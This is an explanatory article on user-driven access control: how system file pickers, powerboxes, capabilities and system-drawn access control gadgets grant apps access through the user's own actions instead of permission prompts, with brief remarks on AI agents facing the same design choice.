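# User-driven access control: granting access through system pickers and user actions instead of permission prompts

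## Permission prompts and the alternative of granting access through the user's own action

In a computer system with user-driven access control, an action a user takes to do a task also grants the access that the task needs. This is an alternative to the permission prompt, in which the system separately asks the user to allow or deny access. The name comes from *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012), although earlier research systems had already applied the idea to choosing files.

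To let a user set a profile picture, an Android app can request permission to read the phone's images. If the user agrees to full access, the app can read the whole library, and it then shows its own screen for choosing a photo. Alternatively, the app can open a system picker, a selection screen that the operating system runs. The user taps a photo there, and the app receives only that photo. Google's *Photo picker* guide recommends this method to developers as the safe one. Apple runs its own picker in a separate process and draws it on top of the app, which cannot read or screenshot the picker's contents. Neither picker needs a permission prompt, because the user grants access to a photo by tapping it.

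The user can set the same profile picture through a system picker or a photo library permission, but the permission also lets the app read every other photo and keep doing so later. Google now treats this extra access as a problem. According to van Maaren and Walker (2025), in *Prioritize media privacy with Android Photo Picker and build user trust*, the Google Play store now lets apps request the broad image and video permissions only when absolutely necessary, which typically means galleries and photo managers. Designers of AI agents, systems in which a language model calls software tools to carry out a user's task, face a similar choice whenever an agent is about to read a file or send a message.

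### App isolation and the older ways of granting access

This matters only if the system keeps apps away from the photos by default, which desktop systems traditionally did not do. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive the clicks meant for it and write the score to one file. On the Windows, Unix and Macintosh systems of the time, it could also delete any file its user could delete, search the user's email or install a back door. Solitaire probably does none of these things, but an attacker who exploits a bug in it could do all of them.

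Phones isolate apps from one another by default. Android gives each app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, stops one app from reading another's data, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* page. Apple's phones give each app its own home directory, and an app can reach anything beyond it only through services the operating system provides, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. Web browsers separate sites from one another in a similar way.

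Isolation serves the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access its current task needs. Solitaire, for example, needs the score file only when the user saves a score. Miller and colleagues argue that no fixed policy written in advance can satisfy this principle, because the least access a program needs changes as it runs. Complete isolation is too restrictive, since Solitaire could not save a score to a file the user chose. The system therefore needs a way to give access back, and before user-driven designs there were three main ways to do so.

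The crudest approach was to give every program full access. Desktop systems did this with files, and phones did it with the clipboard. Early Android did it with photos too, as Felt, Ha and colleagues discovered by accident in *Android Permissions* (2012). They had written a quiz question about the camera permission and later learned that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission. Open access never interrupts users, but it abandons least privilege and doesn't match their expectations. Participants in the user studies by Roesner and colleagues expected clipboard data to stay private until they pasted it.

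For other resources, early versions of Android showed the user a list of permissions when installing an app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Accepting gave the app standing access, which it could use later without further user action. Users had to decide before they had opened the app, when they could hardly judge what it needed. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory, and in both groups only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Most users got no protection from the lists, though a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a particular time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

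Apple's iOS prompted users when an app first tried to use a resource, and Android adopted the same model in version 6.0. The prompt now appears closer to when the app needs the resource, but the user's first answer for a given app and permission also decides every later request of the same kind. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) could therefore calculate the system's later decisions from a single response. Someone who lets an app read the phone's location to find a nearby café has also let it read the location on the way home. It is unclear whether people would agree to those later requests, a doubt that *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) had already raised about iOS. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) investigates how, on Android 16, an app that holds one permission in a group can also gain a related one without a new prompt.

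Prompts also become less effective with repetition. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) treats human attention as a shared, finite resource that every prompt uses up. After enough repetitions, people click a warning away without reading it, and the habit carries over to warnings that look similar. The paper cites a study of the Windows dialogs that ask for administrator rights, in which most participants clicked through illegitimate prompts while busy with a task. Adding more prompts or wording them better does not obviously help. Roesner and colleagues attribute the underlying problem to the fact that the system cannot detect what the user is doing inside the app, so it has to ask.

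### Admonition and designation

Ka-Ping Yee, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked out much of this in 2004 and named the two alternatives. In security by admonition, the system warns the user or asks for confirmation when a program is about to do something the user might not want. In security by designation, the user's action in giving a command also gives the program the authority to carry it out. The user designates a particular thing, such as a file, a photo or a recipient, by selecting or naming it. People who attach a file to an email do this without noticing, and they do not expect to be asked whether the recipient may read the attachment.

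Yee illustrated the difference with a map of all the actions a program might take. An irregular region contains the actions that the user would accept in the present situation, and a rectangle laid over it contains the actions that the system's fixed policy allows. A policy has limited detail, so it can only approximate what the user wants. It also stays the same from day to day, so it has to allow whatever the user might want from the program on other occasions. Large parts of the rectangle therefore lie outside the acceptable region.

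When a program attempts an action inside the rectangle, a prompt interrupts the user whether or not the user would have accepted the action. The prompt may prevent harm if the user would have refused, but otherwise it has no benefit and makes the next prompt less effective. The system can't tell these cases apart because it can't detect where the acceptable region ends. It can only prompt more or less often, based on an estimate of what most users would accept. This tradeoff gets worse the further the rectangle extends beyond the region, and Yee concluded that violating least privilege is what causes security and convenience to conflict.

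Yee's second drawing removes the large rectangle. The program starts with minimal abilities, and each user command expands the boundary enough to include the commanded action. Everything harmful stays outside the boundary, where the program can't request it, so no prompt is needed. The user is also better placed to decide, because they know why they started a request but may not know why a program started one.

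Yee turned this into a method for designers. A designer about to ask the user "Is action X acceptable?" should instead consider "How was action X specified?" and trace the action to its origin. If the origin is something the user did on the screen, the designer moves that part of the interface out of the app and into software the user trusts, usually the operating system, which then passes the authority to the app along with the user's choice. Yee applied this to email worms, which spread by mailing themselves to new victims. Users specify a recipient by picking a name from an address book or typing an address, so Yee proposed that the operating system run the address book and return a "mail handle", a token that lets a program send mail to that one address. Ordinary programs would lose their general access to the network, and a worm would have no handles to use. Applying the same method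 to files leads to the powerbox, a trusted file chooser that gives an app access to only the chosen file.

Yee did not think that designation could replace every prompt. Sometimes the system has no access to the act that would convey the authority, the choice passes through other systems that cannot be trusted, or finer control would take too much effort to build. Phishing is especially difficult because a victim who clicks a link in an email and lands on paypai.com, an imitation of PayPal's site, is following an address chosen by the sender. The system cannot distinguish this person from one who wanted to visit paypai.com, since the intention exists only in the user's mind. Warnings also remain necessary where users are likely to grant something they do not want, either by mistake or because the system's controls are too coarse to express what they do want. Even then, Yee preferred warnings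 that inform without interrupting, such as showing typed text in red when the user has never given the receiving site a name.

Felt and colleagues sorted 83 smartphone permissions by the mechanism that suited each best. They judged that the system could grant 55% automatically, because misuse would be easy to undo or merely annoying. Another 23% suited what they call trusted UI, meaning pickers, review screens and system-drawn buttons that form part of the user's task. The remaining permissions needed prompts during use (16%) or warnings at installation (6%). The user's own action could therefore cover only about half of the permissions serious enough to involve the user. The other half included things that no user sets in motion at the time, such as a security app erasing the messages on a stolen phone. The ratio of trusted UI to prompts was higher in popular apps. Under this scheme, the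 twenty most popular free iPhone apps would have averaged 0.60 trusted UI elements and 0.25 prompts each.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

The trusted software in Yee's recipe can hand over a capability, which is a reference to a resource that includes the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this an "unforgeable ticket" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Most operating systems instead attach to each file an access control list of the users who may open it. A program refers to the file by name, and the system separately checks the list. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that this separation of naming from permission is the important difference between the two designs. In a pure capability system, a program cannot refer to a file without also holding the right to use it. Apart from the capabilities it starts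 with and those for things it creates, it gains new ones only when another program that already holds them passes them on.

Separating the two causes the confused deputy problem, which takes its name from a "nearly true story" about the timesharing company Tymshare in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output. Extra checks would not have fixed the problem cleanly. The compiler could not reject files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output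 there, and a list of forbidden names would need a new entry for every new sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for each file. If users had been required to supply a capability instead of a name, the accident could not have happened, because this user had no capability for the billing file.

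### Copying a file with cp and with cat

Miller and colleagues show the same difference in two everyday Unix commands. Both copy the contents of one file into another:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first case the shell, the program that reads typed commands, passes cp only the names "foo.txt" and "bar.txt", and cp must open the files itself. Because the user could name any file, cp must already have the right to read and write all the files the user can. This is the least access cp needs, so even strictly applying least privilege does not restrict its access to the user's files.

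In the second case, the shell looks up both names on the user's behalf, opens the files, and gives cat two file descriptors, which are references to the open files. On the disk, cat now needs only the right to read foo.txt and write bar.txt. The user typed two extra symbols and didn't have to answer any questions.

On an ordinary Unix system, both programs run with all of the user's access, so the example is about the access each program needs, not the access it has. A system could remove all of cat's access except to the open files it receives, and cat would still work, while cp would not. File descriptors are also imperfect capabilities because, as Miller and colleagues note, an access control list still governs the channel through which processes pass them to each other. Handing over open files limits which files a program can read or damage, but the program can still misuse the files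 it receives. A corrupted cat, for example, could fill bar.txt with rubbish.

A photo app with permission for the whole library is like cp, and one that receives a single photo from the system picker is like cat. Unlike those commands, though, a phone app is code that the user has no reason to trust, and it might try to interfere with the user's choice.

### Three conditions for treating an action as permission

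A system that accepts a user's action in place of an answer to a prompt has to meet three conditions.

1. The act is authentic. The tap or keystroke must really come from the user, and the user must be looking at the system's real interface at the time. A channel that guarantees both is called a trusted path. An app that could produce its own taps inside the photo picker would soon have the whole library again. The condition is just as important for access control gadgets, the buttons that the system draws inside an app.

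2. The act identifies the resource. A tap on a photo picks out that photo. A tap on "Allow" picks out no photo in particular, and a click on a phishing link leads to an address that somebody else chose.

3. The grant goes no further than the act. Yee's example of failure was the double-click, which on the Windows and Mac OS machines of 2004 both opened documents and launched programs. Worms such as MyDoom and Netsky arrived as email attachments and depended on it. People double-clicked an attachment in order to read it. The click was genuine and it picked out the right file, but it ran the worm with full access to the user's account.

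## File choosers that hand over only the chosen file

A powerbox, or trusted file chooser, looks the same to the user as an ordinary Open dialog. The process that runs it can access all the user's files, so the app no longer needs that access.

### How a powerbox works

Seaborn (2005), in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, explained the idea to the developers of GTK, a toolkit that many Linux apps use to draw their windows. It works as follows:

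1. The app starts without access to the user's documents.
2. When the user clicks Open, the app sends the powerbox a request for a file.
3. The powerbox, which runs as a separate process, shows the chooser.
4. The user selects a file or cancels.
5. If the user selected a file, the powerbox returns its name to the app, together with the right to open it. The app gets no access to the other files on the list.

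There is no confirmation step. Seaborn thought that asking people whether an app may open the file they have just picked would only train them to press "OK".

Seaborn gave the example of a spreadsheet from the internet that exploits a bug in Gnumeric, a Linux spreadsheet program. If Gnumeric runs with all the user's access, the spreadsheet can read the folder that holds the user's login keys and send the keys to its creator. Under a powerbox, the spreadsheet can only write to the file it came from and open a chooser. It could get the keys only if the user went to that folder and selected them, and Seaborn saw no reason why anyone would do that when a chooser appeared unexpectedly. This is plausible, but Seaborn had not tested it on users.

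The app must not draw the chooser itself. It would have to read the user's folders to list them, and the powerbox is meant to withhold that access. The system would also be unable to verify that the user had chosen a file, so a hijacked app could get any file by reporting that the user had chosen it.

Moving the chooser into another process does not fully prevent an app from faking the user's choice of file. One GTK developer suggested running the chooser separately but embedding it in the app's window. Seaborn rejected this because the app would pass the user's key presses to the chooser, and could also forge key presses that spelled out a filename. A separate window had the same weakness on the Linux desktops of the time, because their window system, X11, let any program send key presses to any other. Seaborn planned to put a filter between each app and X11, and accepted that the powerbox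 would remain vulnerable until the filter existed.

### CapDesk and Polaris

The word "powerbox" comes from Marc Stiegler's experimental desktop CapDesk, according to Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006). Stiegler wrote CapDesk in E, a programming language built on capabilities. The user starts CapDesk as a normal program with full access to the user's account. CapDesk then launches its own apps, called caplets, with almost no access. It gives a caplet access to a file when the user double-clicks the file, selects it in a dialog or drags it into a window.

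A bug in a caplet exposes only what the user has given that caplet. As Miller and colleagues point out, a bug in CapDesk still exposes everything. So does any program the user runs outside CapDesk. They also found that some access does not come from choosing files. An email program, for example, needs to reach its mail server, and they expected the user to set up that access once in advance.

Caplets had to be written in E, which was CapDesk's main practical limit. Polaris (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues, 2006), built at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, applied the same idea to existing Windows XP programs without changing them or the operating system.

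Polaris runs each protected program in its own restricted Windows account, which cannot read the user's documents. When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet, Polaris copies it to a folder that the restricted account can reach, starts a synchroniser to keep the copy and the original the same, and launches Excel in that account. The double-click therefore gives Excel the right to edit that spreadsheet and no other. If the user later clicks File Open in Excel, Polaris detects the dialog box, replaces it with one from its powerbox, and makes the selected file available to Excel.

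Excel also needs fonts, shared libraries and a place for temporary files, and no user wants to select these by hand. Polaris supplies them as an "installation endowment", a fixed set of files that the program can use whenever it runs. The endowment is a static policy of the older kind, but it covers files that are the same for every task and contain little information about the user.

Polaris copies the file instead of changing the permissions on the original, because programs such as Word create temporary files in the same folder as the document and would have needed the right to write to the whole folder. Users also often lack the right to change permissions on network drives. With a copy, the program can no longer change the original once the synchroniser stops, even if the machine crashes, and there are no leftover permissions to clean up.

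The developers also had to make clear which program would receive a file. A macro virus in Excel could open a file dialog on top of a Word window, and the user might then pick a file thinking it was going to Word. Polaris therefore puts a name chosen by the user in the title bar of every window and dialog belonging to a protected program. Any Windows program could also send commands to any window, a weakness like the one Seaborn described in X11. The second test version of Polaris blocked this, but doing so broke copy and paste for text and had other side effects that needed workarounds.

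The pilot began in June 2005 with 15 people at HP Labs, 10 elsewhere in HP and some outside the company. The developers added four more HP users after releasing the second version in June 2006. According to Stiegler and colleagues, most users were unaware of Polaris, and one executive used it for several days before hearing that it was on the machine. They also write that viruses ran in protected programs on several users' machines and did no harm beyond the restricted account. These are the developers' own anecdotes about a few dozen people, many of them colleagues. The pilot had no comparison group, and the developers did not report the number of infections or how often people gave up and used a right-click menu to open a file without protection. The pilot shows that people could work in ordinary Windows programs under a powerbox with little disruption, but it is weak evidence about how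 much harm a powerbox prevents.

The developers acknowledged several limitations in Polaris. It handled linked files badly, such as a spreadsheet that refers to other spreadsheets. Many games failed because Polaris was incompatible with Direct3D, Microsoft's graphics system. The encryption program PGP would not run either. Polaris also did not restrict network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor. A powerbox controls which files a program can reach, but a separate mechanism is needed to restrict where the program can send them. HP had no plans to turn Polaris into a product.

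### File choosers in current systems

On Linux, the way existing apps used file choosers made powerboxes harder to introduce. GTK treated the chooser as a window that belonged to the app, which could alter it while it was open. A powerbox needs the app to simply make a request and wait for the answer, as Windows and the Qt toolkit already allowed. In December 2005 Seaborn released a GTK powerbox for Plash, a restricted environment for running Linux programs. It worked with a simple text editor but had problems with Gnumeric, the program in Seaborn's example. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory later built a similar chooser for KDE, another Linux desktop.

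Flatpak, a system for packaging and isolating Linux apps, ran into the same difficulty. Early Flatpak apps drew their own choosers, which could show only files inside the sandbox, the closed-off area where the app runs. Partly for this reason, developers gave their apps broad file permissions, according to a reply in the Flathub forum thread *How much filesystem permissions are too much?*. Flatpak now has a file chooser portal, a system service that shows the dialog for the app. Current versions of GTK and Qt use it automatically, so most developers do not have to change their code. By default, a Flatpak app cannot read the user's documents. According to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, choosing a file in the dialog implicitly grants the app access to that file.

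The chosen file reaches the app through a second service, the document portal, which shows each app a special folder containing only the files it may use. Flatpak's *Document portal* lists separate rights to read a file, write to it and pass access on to other apps. Access can last for one session or permanently, and Flatpak's *File Chooser* specifies that files the user picks stay accessible across sessions. The app can suggest a starting folder and set the dialog's title and the label on the accept button. Seaborn's design also let the app suggest a starting folder but did not let it fill in a file's full path, so a hijacked program could get a sensitive file only if the user specifically chose it.

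Mac App Store apps run in the App Sandbox, which gives each one a private container for its data. The Eclectic Light Company's *The app sandbox and how it protects* (2016) notes that Apple calls the protected Open and Save dialogs the PowerBox, the original name for this kind of file chooser. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, the system shows these dialogs in a separate process and extends the app's sandbox to include whatever the user selects. Dragging a file onto the app's icon in the Dock has the same effect. The developer decides in advance whether the app can only read the files users select or can also change them.

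Mothers Ruin Software's *URL Bookmarks and Security-scoping* uses reverse engineering to explain how the dialog passes access to the app. The dialog's process can read all the user's files. When the user picks one, that process gets a token from the kernel. The token is a line of text containing the file's path, the right to read or write it, and a code computed from the rest of the line with a secret key. The app gives the token back to the kernel, which checks the code and grants access to that path. If an app edits the path in its token, the code no longer matches, and the app can't compute a new one without the key. The token is therefore close to the "unforgeable ticket" that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

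The kernel picks a new key each time the Mac starts, so old tokens stop working after a restart. To keep its access, an app creates a security-scoped bookmark, a saved record of the file that it can exchange for a fresh token later. Without a bookmark, access ends when the app closes, as AppCoda's *Deploying Mac Apps Outside App Store* explains. A system service ties the bookmark to the app's signature and the user's account, so another app cannot use it. Anyone who had the secret behind the bookmarks could forge one for a file the user never selected. In March 2025 Apple moved the secret to more protected storage to fix a security flaw.

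Android has had a system file chooser for documents, the Storage Access Framework, since version 4.4. It lists files on the phone alongside those from other apps that offer documents, such as cloud storage services. An app that opens the chooser needs no storage permission and no account with the cloud service. It receives an address for the chosen document, with the right to read it and usually to change it. That right lasts until the phone restarts, but the app can have the system keep it for longer without another prompt to the user.

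The File System Access API does the same job for websites in Chrome and related browsers. A page can open the chooser only after the user clicks or presses a key on the page. The page can then read the file the user picks, but the browser asks the user for permission before the page first changes it. If the user names a file in a Save dialog, the browser doesn't need to ask, because the user has already chosen to let the page write there. Access normally ends when the user closes all of the site's tabs. On a later visit, the browser asks again and may offer to allow access every time.

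| System | File or folder | Read or write | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS App Sandbox | Either; a folder includes everything inside it | The developer chooses read-only or read/write for all selected files | Until the app closes, or across restarts if the app saves a bookmark |
| Flatpak portals | Either | Read-only unless the chooser reports write access | Across sessions |
| Storage Access Framework | Either; a folder includes its subfolders | Read, and usually write | Until the phone restarts, or longer if the app keeps the grant |
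| File System Access API | Either | Read at first, with a prompt before changing an opened file | Usually until the user closes the site's tabs; the user can allow longer |

In all four systems, the user decides which file the app gets but has much less say over how long the app keeps access. A Mac or Android app can turn a single selection into lasting access without telling the user, and Flatpak grants lasting access by default. Only the browser shows a prompt before extending access, which reintroduces permission prompts into a design meant to avoid them.

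Standing access can also be hard to see afterwards. In the Flathub thread *Permanently punching through Flatpak Sandbox*, a developer had asked the user to select a folder, but the folder did not appear in Flatseal, a tool for viewing app permissions. The developer concluded that the app had no access to it. Another member explained that the access existed and would survive restarts. Flatseal lists only the permissions that a developer sets in advance, not those that a user grants through a chooser. Users can list the chooser's grants with a typed command, and *Flatpak – a look behind the portal* (2018) describes other commands that show which apps can use a file and remove it from the portal. Few people who pick a file in a dialog will run these commands. Chromium's *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features* sets a higher standard, under which users can revoke access at any time,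 preferably through a control that is easy to find.

### Files that refer to other files

Linked spreadsheets were a problem for Polaris, and linked files are still a problem for sandboxed apps. In the Apple developer forum thread *Accessing linked files when sandboxed*, a developer describes an app whose documents refer to images and other files stored elsewhere on the Mac. When a user opens such a document, the app can read the document but not the files it refers to. Asking the user to select every image would be tedious, and the developer expected people to start clicking through the dialogs without checking.

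An Apple engineer suggested asking the user to select the deepest folder that contains all the linked files. This works well if the files are close together, but if one image is on the desktop and another is in the Documents folder, that folder is the user's entire home directory. The developer worried that users would ask why the app needed access to all of it. Another participant proposed copying each file into the app's own storage when the user first adds it, but the developer wanted the files to stay where they were.

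Yee's question, "How was action X specified?", helps to separate images the user has already designated from those the user has not. If the user added the image to the document through an Open dialog, the system only has to remember that choice. Apple provides document-relative bookmarks for this. The app stores them inside a project document and can reach the files they point to when it opens the project again. They seem to be rare, since Mothers Ruin Software reports that almost every security-scoped bookmark it has seen belongs to an app instead of a document.

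If the document came from somebody else, its author chose the links. If the system automatically opened every linked file, a malicious spreadsheet could get the user's login keys opened by linking to them. It is therefore hard to avoid asking the user. The developer in the Apple thread wanted a single dialog listing all the linked files for review. That is still a permission prompt, but it would appear once, name the exact files, and grant far less than access to the home directory.

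Companion files, such as a film's subtitles, are easier to handle. A Mac app can declare in advance which types of file accompany its documents, and the system then gives it access to the companion file along with the document the user picked. The user has not selected the subtitles, but the extra access is small and easy to predict.

### Recent-file lists

Most document apps have a menu of recently opened files. If the app draws the menu, the system cannot tell whether the user picked a file or the app faked the choice, so it cannot treat the choice as permission to open the file. The app therefore needs standing access to every file on the list. On a Mac, it can keep this access by saving a bookmark for each file.

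In *lets take security to the next level*, Quigley suggests that the security system could keep a separate list of recent files for each app. In Quigley's example, a user opens a picture that takes control of the photo viewer. The attacker can then reach that picture, the viewer's settings and the user's recently opened photos, but not the rest of the disk. This is much better than full access, although the recent photos may well be the ones the user cares about most. Access could be narrower still if the system also drew the menu of recent files. The app would then receive only the file the user clicked on, just as it does with the file chooser.

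### Whole folders, backup and search

Some tasks need access to a whole folder. A code editor works on an entire project, and the developer in the Flathub thread was writing a program to manage game modifications, which had to read and write in folders the user chose. Selecting each file would be pointless because the program creates new ones all the time. A person who points an AI agent at a project folder grants the same kind of access.

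When a user grants access to a folder, they see its name, but the app gets everything inside, including subfolders the user may have forgotten and files added later. Android limits the worst mistakes by not letting users grant newer apps access to the top level of the phone's storage or the Download folder. *Modern AppKit File Permissions* notes that some items that appear in a Mac folder may be stored elsewhere, so an app may need further prompts and several bookmarks for what the user thinks of as one folder. The app may have to ask again when the contents change.

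Flatpak can also narrow a folder grant by making it read-only. A proposed change to GNOME's *filechooser* added this option for folders, which the dialog already offered for single files. A user who wants an app to index a folder of photographs can then select read-only access when choosing the folder, so the app can't accidentally delete them.

File choosers don't suit backup and search tools well, because these tools need to cover files the user has not thought about. Someone who had to select each file for a backup would probably leave out some files that they later lost. macOS handles these tools through a separate setting, full disk access, which the user has to turn on in System Settings because an app cannot do so itself. Android has a similar setting for file managers and backup apps. Developers of Flatpak apps can request access to the home directory or nearly the whole file system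 in advance, although the documentation tells them to prefer portals wherever possible.

Flatpak controls file reading, file writing and network access separately, so a search tool could be allowed to read the entire home directory but not to change anything or connect to the internet. If the tool were hijacked, it could still read private documents but would have no direct way to send them out, a protection that Polaris lacked. Online backup tools cannot work under this restriction because they need to read everything and send it elsewhere, so their users have to trust the software itself.

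## Buttons drawn by the system inside an app

A file chooser works because the user has a list of files to pick from, but a camera has no such list. Someone who wants to take a picture in a messaging app presses the app's camera button, and the operating system cannot tell what the press means because the app drew the button. Roesner and colleagues proposed that the system draw the button instead. The app decides where on its screen this access control gadget, or ACG, should go, but trusted software draws it and receives the clicks, so a click on a camera gadget can count as permission to take a picture.

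Gadgets can control access to almost everything that belongs to the user: devices such as the camera, microphone and location sensor; calls and texts; the clipboard and address book; settings such as wiping the phone; and content stored in other apps. An app starts with none of this access, but it does have a network connection, because Roesner and colleagues thought that approving network access was too much to ask of most users. An app that receives a photo can therefore send it anywhere, just as a virus under Polaris could send out the open document.

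### From the click to the photo

Each type of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program that controls all access to that resource. For example, the camera monitor manages every camera on the device, supplies the camera gadgets and tracks which apps may use the cameras. The maker of the operating system must sign each monitor, and new monitors can come with new hardware, much as device drivers do.

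Roesner and colleagues built their prototype in ServiceOS, a research system that already isolated apps from one another. Taking a picture works as follows:

1. The app calls `EmbedACG((x,y), "camera", "take-picture")`, which requests a picture-taking gadget at a particular place in the app's window.
2. The kernel starts the camera monitor if necessary, assigns that part of the screen to it and announces the new gadget with a `StartUp()` message.
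3. The user clicks the gadget. The kernel sends an `InputEvent()` message to the monitor, with anonymous codes for the app and for the running copy of it.
4. The monitor takes a photo using the system's existing camera software.
5. The monitor calls `InitContentTransfer()` to have the kernel pass on the photo.
6. The kernel delivers the photo to the app with a `PushContent()` message.

The app never controls the camera. It receives one photo, taken when the user clicked, and needs another click to get a second one.

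### Protecting the display and the click

A click can count as permission only if there is a trusted path between the user and the gadget. A malicious app might try to change what the user sees or fake the click, and the kernel has to prevent both.

The simplest attack would be for an app to repaint the gadget, so that a button granting location access appeared to be labeled "Next page". Display isolation prevents this: the kernel does not let the app change the gadget's pixels, though the app chooses where to put the gadget.

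The app might instead draw over a gadget, as in Roesner and colleagues' example of an app that covers the labels on the copy and paste gadgets with labels that reverse their meaning. The kernel therefore accepts clicks on a gadget only while all of it is visible, and the gadget turns grey if anything covers part of it. Gadgets must also be opaque. Otherwise an app could lay a transparent gadget over one of its own buttons, and the user would click the gadget without seeing it.

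An app could also trick a user into clicking a genuine gadget. A game, for example, could get the player to click repeatedly on one spot, then put a camera gadget there just before the next click. To prevent this, the kernel activates a gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. A gadget that moves becomes inactive again for a while, and a fade-in animation shows when it is ready. Roesner and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that users would not find the delay inconvenient. The developers of Chrome and Firefox had made the same assumption about their own delays.

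To stop apps from faking clicks, the kernel accepts input only from physical devices, such as a mouse, keyboard, touchscreen or microphone, and sends it only to the program the user is interacting with. No app can generate input for another program, which removes the weakness that Seaborn had to work around in X11. The kernel also draws the mouse pointer whenever it is over a gadget, because an app could otherwise show a false pointer and mislead users about where they were clicking.

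An app can still draw an imitation gadget, but this is much less dangerous than a fake password box, which captures the secret people type into it. A click on a fake camera button goes to the app but doesn't give it access to the camera.

### Gadgets inside embedded content

A web page often contains material from other companies, so it can be unclear who receives access. In one of the paper's examples, an advertisement on publisher.com copies the look of the site and includes a location gadget. A reader might click the gadget to share their location with the publisher, but the advertiser would receive it.

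By default, only the outermost app or page can therefore embed working gadgets, since Roesner and colleagues assumed that users are more aware of it than of anything inside it. It can extend this right to the content it contains. When a program requests a gadget, the kernel runs a check called `CanEmbed`:

1. If the program is the outermost one, the kernel allows the gadget.
2. If another program contains it, the kernel checks whether the containing program lets it embed a gadget for this resource. If not, the kernel refuses.
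3. If the containing program does allow it, the kernel repeats the check on the containing program.

An advertisement inside a weather widget on a news site can use a location gadget only if the widget allows the advertisement to use one and the news site allows the widget to use one. If either permission is denied, the gadget still appears but does nothing. A containing program can grant or deny permission in advance, or wait until the kernel contacts it.

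Access also stays with the program that received it. If a reader clicks a location gadget in a permitted advertisement, the surrounding site does not get the reader's location. An embedded program that already has lasting access keeps it wherever it appears, because `CanEmbed` controls only the use of new gadgets.

### How long access lasts

Roesner and colleagues distinguish four durations of access. One-time access covers a single operation, such as taking a picture. Session access lasts for an activity, such as recording a video. Scheduled access recurs under conditions the user has set, such as sending a monthly text about the rent. Permanent access has no such limit.

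For one-time and session access, the user's actions show how long the app needs the resource. A click on the camera gadget takes one picture, and a recording starts with one press and ends with another.

Scheduled access happens without a click at the time, but the user still has to enter the schedule, so the paper proposes a schedule gadget, a control that the system draws for this purpose. A user would set a backup app to run every 12 hours through the gadget, and the system would give the app access only at those times. The schedule can also depend on location, as when an app sends a text when the user arrives somewhere.

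Some apps need permanent access because they respond to events that can't be scheduled, such as a game that sends a text whenever someone beats the high score. Users also grant permanent access through a gadget, but the resource monitor can add a confirmation prompt, and an app store can review the app more strictly. These obstacles are meant to discourage developers from requesting permanent access they don't need. The paper's audit of popular Android apps suggests that the obstacles would affect few developers, since only 5% of the apps truly needed permanent access.

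For one-time access, unlike the longer kinds, the monitor takes the photo as soon as the user clicks and gives the app only the result. If the system instead opened the camera interface to the app for a single call, the app could choose when to make that call. The user might click while pointing the phone at a receipt, and the app could wait until the camera faced something else.

One-time access would not work for navigation, which needs a stream of new positions. For session and permanent access, the monitor records the app's permission in an access control list and lets the app call the interface directly. A session ends when the user stops it or closes the app. The system may alert the user if a session is still running after they stop interacting with the app. The gadget may no longer be on the screen when the user wants to withdraw access, so the system also needs a control panel that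 the user can always reach, for example by pressing Ctrl-Alt-Del.

### Combined gadgets, content from other apps and keyboard shortcuts

An app that tags photos with their location needs access to both the camera and the location, and clicking two gadgets for every photo would be tedious. A composed gadget grants both with a single click. Its monitor has no access to either resource. It passes the click to the camera and location monitors, along with a transaction number that lets the app match the photo to the place. Apps can use only the combinations that the system offers, because otherwise an app that needed just the camera could embed a gadget that grants access to every resource.

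Apps can also provide gadgets for their own data. Facebook could offer one that gives another app the user's list of friends. Roesner and colleagues used the same mechanism to build a content picker that works across apps. When the user clicks "Choose content", the picker opens a screen where each source of content displays its items in its own gadget. The prototype included a gadget for the cloud storage service Dropbox. When the user selects a Dropbox file, the kernel fetches it from Dropbox and gives it to the app that embedded the button. Unlike a powerbox, the picker cannot read the file, so a bug in it would expose less data.

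Gadgets can also be text boxes, which the prototype uses for details such as a surname or card number. These boxes can fill in what the user has entered before. The app receives the text only after the user leaves the box, and it cannot access the other saved entries.

Keyboard shortcuts, which many people prefer, can also grant access. When the user presses Ctrl-V, the kernel recognises the combination before the app can interfere and notifies the clipboard monitor, which gives the app the copied content. Dragging an object into a window works similarly, and the paper suggests that saying "Take a picture" could do the same for the camera. Apps that provide gadgets for their own data cannot register shortcuts, because there would be too many conflicts to resolve. An app may still use an existing shortcut for another purpose. For example, a terminal can keep using Ctrl-C to stop a command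 and ignore the clipboard permission.

### Letting developers restyle a gadget

Developers want buttons that suit their apps. One app may use location to "search nearby" and another to "check in here", and the same standard button would describe neither very well. But if developers can change a gadget freely, a malicious one can make it look like something else. Roesner and colleagues considered three options:

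- **No restyling.** This protects users from disguised gadgets. It may also push developers to request permanent access, since they could then design any button they liked.
- **A fixed set of choices.** Developers can adjust properties such as colour and size, within values that the system allows.
- **Any design, after review.** Developers submit a custom gadget for approval, much as they submit apps to an app store.

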